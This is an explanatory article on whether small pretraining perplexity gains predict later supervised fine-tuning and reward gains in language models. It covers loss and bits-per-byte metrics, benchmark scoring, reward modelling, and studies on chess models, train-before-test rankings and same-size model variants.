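# Whether small-scale pretraining perplexity gains predict fine-tuning and reward gains in language models

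## How perplexity, fine-tuning scores and reward are measured

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), given the text so far. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They usually track progress by perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text it did not see in training. Pretraining produces a base model, and further training on example answers and human preferences turns it into an assistant that responds to requests.

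Research on new architectures, optimizers and data mixes often stops after small-scale pretraining. Suppose a team adds a new component to a model with 300 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), pretrains it alongside an otherwise identical model, and finds that the new version has 1% lower perplexity. That result alone doesn't show whether the new version would make a better assistant, because researchers measure an assistant's quality at later stages, on different data and in different units.

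### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Pretraining adjusts the parameters so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a held-out text of N tokens, the pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability per token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The loss $L$ is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$. Lower is better for both, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023), a paper on comparing language models across computing budgets, interprets perplexity as the vocabulary size of a model that guesses uniformly, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as one choosing blindly among 20 tokens. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes perplexity as the geometric mean of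 the number of real choices at each step.

A given fall in loss lowers perplexity by the same percentage from any starting point. If the loss falls by 0.02 nats, from 3.00 to 2.98, perplexity falls by about 2%, from 20.09 to 19.69. The 1% in the example is therefore a fall of 0.01 nats. It means that the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token has risen by a hundredth of its value, say from 5.00% to 5.05%. That is an average over every token in the text, and the probabilities of the tokens that matter for a later task may have changed by much more or not at all.

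Some details of the calculation can produce a gain of this size on their own. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes how evaluators split long documents into windows that fit the model. The first tokens of each window are hard to predict because little text precedes them. A model with longer windows has fewer such tokens, which by itself lowers its perplexity.

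A larger problem is that models may use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. The loss is averaged over tokens, and two tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of them. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) illustrates this with untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Such a model's perplexity equals its vocabulary size, so a model with 8,000 possible tokens scores far better than one with 100,000, although neither has learned anything.

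The usual remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes (B), a number that does not depend on the tokenizer:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Perplexity and bits per byte can rank two models differently when their tokens differ in average length. A model with a loss of 3.0 nats per token and an average of 4 bytes per token has a perplexity of 20, while one with a loss of 2.4 nats and 3 bytes per token has a perplexity of 11. But the first model needs fewer bits to encode the same text, 1.08 per byte compared with 1.15.

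However, bits per byte still favors some tokenizers, because tokenizers build their vocabularies from data and common strings are already single tokens before the model is trained. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Untrained models using two released tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte, much more than any plausible gain from a new component. The safest comparison uses the same tokenizer for both models, and perplexity and bits per byte then always rank them in the same order.

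### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer and stop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar.

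Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model further on example answers. It is usually called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with responses. SFT minimizes the same loss as pretraining, generally over the response tokens only, on a far smaller and narrower set of texts.

Reward-model training changes the objective. People, or another language model, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model then learns to give the better response the higher score. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, show the standard construction: take a pretrained language model, add a small output layer on top, and have that layer turn the model's internal representation of prompt and response into a single number. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the pairwise preference loss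 is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the first response is better, an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 1 in favor of the preferred response gives 73% and 0.31, and a gap of 2 gives 88% and 0.13. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss, and a reward score has no natural zero.

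In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model (now called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, and many others subtract a penalty, so that the policy π maximizes

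$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model after SFT, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes it as now being one part of a longer post-training sequence, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A base model's post-training headroom is how much it can still gain from the whole sequence, and two base models with equal perplexity may differ in headroom.

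### How multiple-choice benchmarks are scored

A downstream score measures how well a model does on a task other than text prediction. For small models, the most common downstream scores come from multiple-choice tests of commonsense. In HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, in PIQA the sensible way to reach a practical goal, and in WinoGrande the right word to fill a blank. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for such tests, lists four options per question for HellaSwag and two for the others. Random guessing therefore scores 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande, so 55% is a respectable result on HellaSwag but a poor one on the other two.

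A base model can take these tests without generating text. In the cloze format, the evaluator appends each option to the question, adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the option's tokens, and counts the question as correct if the right option has the highest total. Longer answers tend to have lower totals because they contain more tokens, so evaluators commonly divide each total by the answer's length. For example, suppose the right answer totals −12 over 24 characters and the wrong one −9 over 15. The wrong answer has the higher total, but the right answer has the higher score per character (−0.50 against −0.60). For WinoGrande, the evaluator instead puts each candidate in the blank and scores only the words that follow. Those words are the same in both cases, so no length correction is needed.

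The alternative is to print the options with letters and score the letters. Small models do badly at this. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that all 49 released models they tested scored at chance in the letter format. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring methods on 26 models of 2 billion parameters and also favoured the cloze format. They judged a method by whether its scores rise during training, are clearly distinguishable from chance and rank the models in a stable order. On those criteria, the probability of the correct answer beat other metrics in 93% of comparisons, while accuracy won only 6%. Accuracy rises only when the correct option overtakes the others, so it does not reflect steady improvement before that point. Qian, Samuel and colleagues concede that their criteria reward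 a clear signal, which is not always a valid one.

The test format can also change between stages. *Global PIQA* (2025), a version of PIQA in more than 100 languages, scores base models by comparing length-normalized probabilities but has instruction-tuned models write out an answer. Part of a score increase after fine-tuning may therefore come from the change in format.

### Two meanings of "reward gain"

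Papers report reward gains of two sorts, and a better base model could produce either one without the other.

One kind of reward gain is a more accurate reward model. To measure it, a team builds one reward model on the old base model and one on the new, then trains both on the same preference data. Each reward model's preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher, and chance is 50%.

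The second kind of reward gain is a higher reward reached by the trained policy. To measure it, researchers put each base model through SFT and reinforcement learning, then compare the average scores of the trained policies' responses. The comparison makes sense only if the same reward model scores both policies, since different reward models use different scales. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports such averages for models of 135 to 500 million parameters, applying the same reward model to every model on a given dataset. On a set of children's stories, the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters averages −0.52, and the 360-million-parameter version averages +1.35. The larger model averages +3.08 on news articles, but this does not mean that it handles news better than stories. The penalty β also affects the comparison,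 because a policy trained with a lower β can gain reward by moving further from its starting point.

In *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a new way of training reward models and measured preference accuracy separately from the performance of the resulting policies. Preference accuracy rose only slightly, but policies trained against the new reward model won 2.48% more often on a dialogue task judged by GPT-4. Reward can also rise without responses getting better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making responses longer, whereas a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept their length much more stable. Careful studies therefore add an outside check, such as human judges or a stronger model.

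### Two measures of prediction

To test whether perplexity predicts any of these results, researchers rank several models by perplexity and check how closely that ranking matches the ranking by later score. Four imaginary models illustrate the two usual measures of agreement. The table gives their perplexities and two possible sets of results after fine-tuning.

| Model | Perplexity | Score, case 1 | Score, case 2 |
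|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 | 61 | 63 |
| B | 19.8 | 64 | 64 |
| C | 19.6 | 62 | 65 |
| D | 19.4 | 65 | 61 |

Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) compares each model's place in the two orders, best first. With d for the difference in places and n for the number of models, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's ρ runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. In case 1, only B and C have swapped places, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ is 0.8. Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs in which the model with lower perplexity also has the higher score. Four models make six pairs, and the model with lower perplexity scores higher in five of them, or 83%.

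In case 2, D has the best perplexity and the worst score, while the other three are in the right order. Perplexity picks the better-scoring model in three of the six pairs, the same as chance. ρ is −0.2, below the average of 0 for a random order, because it squares the differences in rank and D's is three places. Both measures ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so swapping two models with adjacent ranks lowers each measure by the same amount whether their scores are a tenth of a point or ten points apart. Four models are also too few to prove much, since a random order would give a ρ of 0.8 or more one time in six.

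Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, chose pairwise accuracy because developers usually pick the best of a few candidates. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, giving 1,225 pairs to compare. Some papers use Kendall's τ, which, without ties, is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Qian and colleagues, for example, ranked the same six 2-billion-parameter Norwegian models under two reasonable scoring setups. The two rankings had a τ of −0.6, meaning that 12 of the 15 pairs switched order.

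### Why researchers use small models

Researchers test on small models mainly because of cost. Pretraining one of the largest models takes months, and fine-tuning every candidate, or every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in training), would multiply the cost. Zeng and colleagues give this as their reason for working with 1 billion parameters. Developers of large models also run small-scale tests. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, the Allen Institute for AI tested data mixes on models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Compared with the natural mix of web text, its optimized mix lowered bits per byte from 0.719 to 0.617 on a set of easier maths tasks and from 1.017 to 0.995 on question answering. The choice of pretraining data for much larger models was based partly on differences of about this size.

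Experiments on models below 1 billion parameters take even less compute, but fewer tests give useful results. Gu and colleagues note that tasks such as free-form generation, maths and coding tend to provide less useful signals for small base models, which is one reason most tests at this scale are multiple-choice. Because each run takes little compute, a team can train the same model several times with different random seeds. The spread between those runs is the noise floor, and a 1% gain in perplexity that falls within it may be luck.

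## The case that lower pretraining loss carries through to later stages

The simplest reason to expect a perplexity gain to carry over is that every later stage also works on text. A commonsense question followed by its correct answer is ordinary text, and a model scores better in the cloze format when it predicts that text well. SFT minimizes the same loss on new documents, so a base model that already predicts such documents well should start SFT with a lower loss and finish with a lower one.

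The argument extends to reinforcement learning, which can reward only the responses a model produces. Suppose the algorithm samples eight responses to each problem and learns by comparing them. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, at least one of the eight is correct about 8% of the time. Otherwise all eight fail, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If better pretraining raises the success rate to 5%, at least one response is correct about 34% of the time, so the model gets a usable signal more than four times as often.

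Two scaling laws provided early support. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022 how best to divide compute between model size and data. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for models from rival companies. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on its own source code, and that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

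Jared Kaplan, by then at Anthropic, replied with a counterexample. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 share a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The gap opened after pretraining, so loss can predict the final result only among models with comparable later training. A proper test requires holding the later stages fixed, which is too expensive with models of that size.

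### Chess models from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this on chess, pretraining models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games instead of ordinary text. Chess suits this test because moves can be checked against a known solution and even small models play well enough for differences to show.

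The games came from Lichess. Each move became four tokens from a vocabulary of 81: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a flag for special cases such as castling. Otherwise, pretraining worked as it does for language, with models learning to predict the next token on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens.

SFT needed examples of reasoning, which game records do not contain. The researchers had one pretrained model of 200 million parameters propose eight first moves for each puzzle, with several continuations of each. They wrote these lines out one after another as a "reasoning trace", followed by the best line as the answer. They then fine-tuned every model on 33,000 puzzles in this format.

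In the reinforcement learning stage, a model wrote its own trace and then played out the puzzle, with the environment supplying the opponent's replies. It earned a reward of 1 if all its moves matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues ran this stage on 36 combinations of model size (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and amount of pretraining. The main score was pass@1, the probability that a single attempt solves a puzzle, on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

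They summarized the results in one formula:

$$R(C,N,T) = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here R is the pass@1 score of a model with N parameters, T pretraining tokens and pretraining loss L, after C operations of reinforcement learning. (An operation is one arithmetic step, the usual unit of compute.) The constant C_ref is a reference amount, which Shen and colleagues set at 10²⁰ operations. When C equals C_ref the second term is zero, so f(L) is the score that a model with loss L reaches after that much reinforcement learning. The fitted curve is

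$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

A loss of 0.60 gives a score of 9% and a loss of 0.50 gives 24%. The curve gets steeper as loss falls.

The second term describes how fast the score grows. The slope g(N,T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and it takes the form

$$g(N,T) = a + b\log_{10} T + c\log_{10} N$$

The coefficient on tokens, b, is about twice the coefficient on model size, c. For a model with a loss of 0.50, fits at lower reference levels give scores of about 17% after 10¹⁸ operations and 20% after 10¹⁹, so each tenfold increase adds about 4 points. The straight line is only a local approximation, because reward curves flatten near a ceiling and most of the runs stopped well before reaching it.

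Both terms fit well. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after reinforcement learning was −0.93 at a reference level of 10¹⁶ operations and −0.99 at 10²⁰, with lower loss going with higher scores. The correlation strengthened with more compute, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not erase differences between base models. The slope was also higher for models with more pretraining tokens. The Pearson correlation between the slope and the logarithm of the token count, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.84.

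The 0.99 figure needs some care because the scores behind it are read off each run's fitted line. By the paper's formula for compute, even the longest runs of the 20-million-parameter model used fewer than 10¹⁹ operations, so its score at 10²⁰ is an extrapolation. The extrapolated part depends on the line's slope, which varies with pretraining.

Predictions for runs left out of the fit are stronger evidence. Shen and colleagues removed one run at a time, refitted the formula on the other 35 and predicted the missing reward curve. The typical error was 1.0 point when they used the run's measured loss and 1.9 points when they estimated the loss from model size and token count. They then removed all runs of one size at a time. The error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter models, the only case that required extrapolating to a size larger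 than any in the fit.

The fit is weaker after SFT alone and on easy puzzles. After SFT, loss still ranks the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but it explains only 70% of the variation in scores, against 98% after reinforcement learning. Some of this gap may come from the SFT recipe. Shen and colleagues found that they had left out an intended adjustment for longer inputs, and that restoring it improved scores, particularly for smaller models. On easy puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon approached the maximum score, which lowered their slopes and made loss a poorer guide to how fast a model would improve.

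Shen and colleagues also studied how reinforcement learning changed a 50-million-parameter model's choice of moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked in its top three after SFT. This fits the argument that better starting points help later training. In support of that argument, Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Chen and colleagues that next-token prediction implicitly raises the probability of high-quality responses. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started under 5%, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Starting probabilities therefore do not determine the outcome on each puzzle, even though average loss ranks the models well.

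To test the pattern in language, the team pretrained one model of about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and put each through the same sequence of a short final pretraining phase, SFT on worked solutions, and reinforcement learning on maths problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the relationship tightened as reinforcement learning compute increased. The slope again rose with the number of pretraining tokens. This is a weaker test than the chess experiment, because all 14 checkpoints come from a single run and differ only in how long they were pretrained. In both experiments, the reward came from checking against a known answer. A later section covers rewards from preference models.

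### The same fine-tuning for every model

Much of the doubt about perplexity comes from comparisons of released models, where it often disagrees with benchmark scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, argue that the disagreement is partly due to the benchmarks. Some models have seen more material resembling a given test during training, so their scores reflect that exposure as well as their general quality. They propose fine-tuning every model on the benchmark's own training set before scoring it, a method they call train-before-test.

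The researchers fine-tuned 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks including HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. They trained each model on each benchmark for five epochs (passes through the data) at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured perplexity in bits per byte on Wikipedia articles, StackExchange questions and arXiv abstracts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. They left the Gemma family out of the perplexity comparisons because the software measured its perplexity unreliably on long texts.

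The table gives the average agreement between the perplexity ranking and the benchmark rankings. Zhang and colleagues report Kendall's τ, and the last column converts it to pairwise accuracy, ignoring ties.

| Perplexity measured | Benchmarks scored | Models | Kendall's τ | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | All | 0.48 | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | All | 0.74 | 87% |
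| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Base | 0.78 | 89% |
| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 76% |

The third row matters most because developers would like to use a base model's perplexity to predict how it will do after fine-tuning. Commonsense tests gave some of the highest correlations. For perplexity on Wikipedia text, τ was 0.93 with PIQA, 0.91 with HellaSwag and 0.89 with WinoGrande, but 0.66 with the maths test GSM8K. The correlation drops for instruction-tuned models because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while worsening perplexity on general text. A model's perplexity after instruction tuning is therefore no longer a clean measure of its pretraining.

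However, accuracy after fine-tuning can depend on the choice of dataset. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. A ranking of models fine-tuned on a benchmark's own training questions may therefore not hold under a different SFT recipe, at least for reasoning tasks.

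### Accuracy as a function of compute

A third line of evidence skips fine-tuning and asks whether downstream scores of base models improve as smoothly as loss does. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. With the number of tokens per parameter held at 20, they found that accuracy Q follows a law with two fitted parameters:

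$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

C is the pretraining compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α were 0.25, for example, 16 times the compute would halve the left-hand side and raise an accuracy of 50% to 71%. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. A HellaSwag score of 55% becomes 40%, because 55% is 30 points above chance, out of a possible 75.

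They fitted the law on smaller runs and used it to predict benchmark accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error over the 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, with 3.0 on HellaSwag, 1.5 on PIQA and 1.2 on WinoGrande. An S-shaped curve relating evaluation loss to accuracy explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy.

This supports the view that lower loss and higher scores go together, but it weakens the case for loss as a predictor in its own right. Within one training recipe, Krajewski and colleagues needed only compute to predict accuracy with an average error of 1.5 points. When they instead predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, the average error was more than 4 points, because errors in the first step grew in the second.

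The law also predicts accuracy from compute alone, so two models with the same size and token count get the same prediction, whatever their architecture or optimizer. Krajewski and colleagues used a single recipe for architecture and optimizer and name this as a limitation, along with having tested only models fresh from pretraining. Changing the data did affect accuracy, as models trained only on C4, a general web corpus, scored at chance on maths and code, although the law still held for them on general question answering.

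### Large differences in loss and small ones

The studies above mostly compare models whose losses differ widely because the models differ in size or token count. The chess runs cover a 34-fold range in parameters, and the 14 maths checkpoints cover a 20-fold range in tokens. In the train-before-test study, the models with public token counts differ more than 5,000-fold in pretraining compute. More compute lowers loss and raises later scores, so lower loss would accompany higher later scores over such ranges even if a small fall in loss from some other cause did not improve those scores.

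A wide range also raises the correlation itself. Suppose later scores depend on loss plus other influences that loss does not capture, and that the two are independent. If differences in loss account for a spread of 10 points in the scores (one standard deviation) and the other influences for 2 points, the correlation is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+2^2}} = 0.98$$

If models of one size have losses that differ only enough to spread the scores by 1 point, the correlation is 1/√5, or 0.45, even though the effect of loss and the other influences are the same. A correlation of 0.98 across sizes is therefore compatible with a weak one among the candidates a researcher has to choose between.

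The chess formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of a 1% gap in perplexity. Lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.49 raises f(L) from 24.2% to 27.1%. This gain of 2.9 points is larger than the formula's typical error of 1.0 point, so if the curve held for any fall in loss, choosing the model with 1% lower perplexity would usually be right. This is the best quantitative support for the view at this scale.

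There are two reasons not to apply the estimate to new components in language models. First, the fitted lower limit for chess loss is about 0.41, so going from 0.50 to 0.49 closes more than a tenth of the remaining distance to that limit, and a 1% gain in a language model may be a much smaller step. Second, and more important, all the chess models share the same general design, optimizer and data source, so the curve describes the effect of lowering loss with a larger model or longer training. A new component could lower loss by improving predictions that are irrelevant to the later task, and it might then have a smaller effect on the score, or none.

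In Zhang and colleagues' results, much of the agreement between benchmarks after fine-tuning depends on differences in model scale. The average τ was 0.76 across all 61 models but 0.28 among those with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It was 0.30 within the Yi family, whose models all had similar amounts of pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues expected the drop within size groups, since size is the main signal that separates the models.

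Disagreement between benchmarks also limits how accurately perplexity can rank models. When two benchmarks put a pair of models in opposite orders, a perplexity ranking must be wrong on one of them. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks disagree on about 36% of pairs, so perplexity must misorder at least 18% of all pairs, averaged over the benchmarks. For models under 1 billion parameters the minimum is only 9%, but these models range from 70 to 774 million parameters, so part of the agreement between benchmarks again comes from size.

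Differences in training data raise a similar problem. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) compared models trained on different text collections by their few-shot scores, which measure how well a model does a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Perplexity tracked those scores well over a single model's training but did not strongly predict them across models trained on different collections. The 14 maths checkpoints of Shen and colleagues come from a single run, whereas a researcher with a new data mix needs to compare models trained on different data.

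It has not been shown whether a 1% gap between two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, predicts which one will do better later. Testing this requires many models of one size that differ in design or training and go through the same fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues built 50 such variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, and perplexity was a poor guide to which did better after fine-tuning.

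## The case that perplexity misleads among models of the same size

Critics of perplexity accept that larger models and longer training lower the loss and raise later fine-tuning and reward scores. They argue that this link weakens, or even reverses, among models of the same size. Such models can differ in training objective, data, architecture and optimizer settings, and each of these can change which tokens a model predicts well while barely changing its average loss.

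Suppose 2% of the tokens in a held-out text depend on the knowledge that a commonsense test measures. A new data mix lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.2 nats and raises the loss on all other tokens by 0.01 nats. On the 2%, the model's typical probability for the correct token rises by 22%. But the average loss changes by 0.02 × (−0.2) + 0.98 × 0.01, or about +0.006 nats, which makes perplexity 0.6% worse. A researcher who selects on perplexity would therefore reject the mix that is better for the test.

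SFT can widen the gap further, since base models with the same loss may differ in post-training headroom.

### Fifty variants of one model

Zeng and colleagues tested this with their 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, which differed in training objective, data and learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). They ran SFT on every variant for three kinds of task: commonsense questions, retrieval tasks (where the prompt includes documents that may hold the answer) and closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory. The table shows how well perplexity predicted the SFT results across the 1,225 pairs of variants.

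| Task after SFT | Pairwise accuracy of perplexity | Kendall's τ, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 33.2% | −0.34 |
| Retrieval | 38.0% | −0.24 |
| Closed-book | 35.4% | −0.29 |

All three results are well below chance, so perplexity did carry information about the outcome, but the variants with lower perplexity tended to do worse. On commonsense, a developer who always chose the variant with higher perplexity would have been right about two thirds of the time.

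Luck is an unlikely explanation. If perplexity had put the 50 variants in a random order, its pairwise accuracy would fall between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. The true range is somewhat wider, because variants with similar recipes tend to get similar results and so provide fewer than 50 independent observations. But random noise in the scores would cause errors mostly among pairs with nearly equal scores, so accuracy would rise as the gap in scores widened. Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy fell instead, which made perplexity least reliable where choosing the wrong variant would lower the score most.

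Among Zhang and colleagues' base models, which differed widely in size, lower perplexity usually went with higher scores after fine-tuning, so high perplexity is not a good sign in general. The reversal is specific to this pool of same-size variants, and its cause should therefore lie in how they differ.

### Whether mixed training objectives explain the reversal

The most obvious possible cause is the training objective. Some of the variants were trained wholly or partly on objectives other than next-word prediction, such as span corruption, which removes stretches of text and trains the model to restore them. A variant that spends part of its training on span corruption gets less training in next-word prediction, which is all that perplexity measures. If the variant also gains skills that help after SFT, it will have both a higher perplexity and a higher score.

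Mixing objectives in this way can push accuracy below chance even if perplexity perfectly ranks variants with the same objective. Suppose five variants are trained on next-word prediction and five on a mixed objective. Perplexity ranks each group of five correctly, but every mixed-objective variant has a higher perplexity and a higher score than every next-word variant. Perplexity then ranks the 20 pairs within the groups correctly and the 25 pairs between them incorrectly, so its accuracy is 44%.

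If differing training objectives were the whole explanation, perplexity should work again among variants that share an objective. The appendix of Zeng and colleagues' paper lists each variant's recipe, perplexity and commonsense score, so this can be checked. Fifteen variants trained only on next-word prediction. Of their 105 pairs, 99 have different commonsense scores, and the variant with lower perplexity has the better score in 29 of those 99 (29%), slightly worse than in the full pool. A random order of 15 models would give between about 31% and 69% in 95% of cases, so this result alone is only modest evidence of a reversal. But it gives no sign that perplexity predicts commonsense scores better once the other objectives are removed.

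The 15 next-word variants still differ in data as well as learning rate. Among pairs that differ only in learning rate, perplexity predicts correctly in 11 of 67 (16%), its worst result. Changing one optimizer setting is much closer to everyday small-scale research than changing the objective.

These counts cover only commonsense scores, and each variant appears in several pairs, so one learning rate with an odd result can make several pairs wrong. The counts also do not explain why a learning rate that improved text prediction usually led to worse commonsense scores after SFT. Still, they rule out the explanation that perplexity failed only because Zeng and colleagues compared models trained to do different things. Zeng and colleagues concluded that developers need other predictors, and proposed several.

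### Earlier warnings about architecture and data

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues had raised the same doubt three years earlier in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). They compared more than 100 models from ten architecture families, all with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Each model trained for about 524,000 steps on the C4 web corpus with the same tokenizer, then for 100,000 steps on a mixture of language-understanding tests. The paper concluded that an architecture can do well on perplexity and still transfer poorly to later tasks.

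Seven of their models have 738 to 800 million parameters, close enough in size for a fair comparison. The table lists them by pretraining loss. SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD consists of questions about passages.

| Architecture | Parameters | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-softmaxes Transformer | 800M | 1.56 | 79.7 | 89.1 |
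| Gated (GLU) Transformer | 748M | 1.56 | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| Standard Transformer | 738M | 1.61 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer | 739M | 1.69 | 67.1 | 83.8 |
| MLP-Mixer | 739M | 1.73 | 47.8 | 60.9 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 741M | 1.76 | 65.6 | 76.3 |
| Performer | 739M | 2.16 | 52.4 | 30.8 |

Perplexity predicts fine-tuning results better here than the paper's warning might suggest. Leaving out the tie at the top, the model with lower perplexity scores higher in 17 of 20 pairs on SuperGLUE and 18 of 20 on SQuAD. But the losses cover a wide range, with Performer's perplexity about 80% higher than that of the best models. The three leading models are within 0.05 nats of each other, which is closer to the gaps researchers usually have to judge. Among these three, the mixture-of-softmaxes model (which changes how the output probabilities are formed) beats the standard Transformer on both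 tests, as its loss predicts. The gated model also has lower perplexity than the standard Transformer, by about 5%, but scores 4.0 points lower on SuperGLUE.

That reversal may be due more to one poor training run than to the gated design. On SuperGLUE, the gated models score 74.5 at 248 million parameters, slightly less at 748 million, and 82.9 at 2.85 billion. The dip suggests that something went wrong in training the middle model.

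MLP-Mixer is a clearer case of loss failing to predict fine-tuning results. It replaces attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer decides which other tokens matter for each token, with fixed learned weights. Tay and colleagues used it only in the encoder. With 739 million parameters, it reaches a loss of 1.73, slightly better than the 1.75 of a standard Transformer with 223 million, but it scores 47.8 on SuperGLUE compared with the Transformer's 74.0. As the Mixer grows from 67 to 739 million parameters, its loss falls from 2.15 to 1.73 while its SuperGLUE score drops from 55.1 to 47.8. The convolutional models, which mix information mainly between nearby tokens, also do worse after fine-tuning than their loss suggests. Tay and colleagues attribute this to the tests, many of which require the encoder to compare separate parts of the input, such as a question and a passage, which attention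 does more easily than convolutions.

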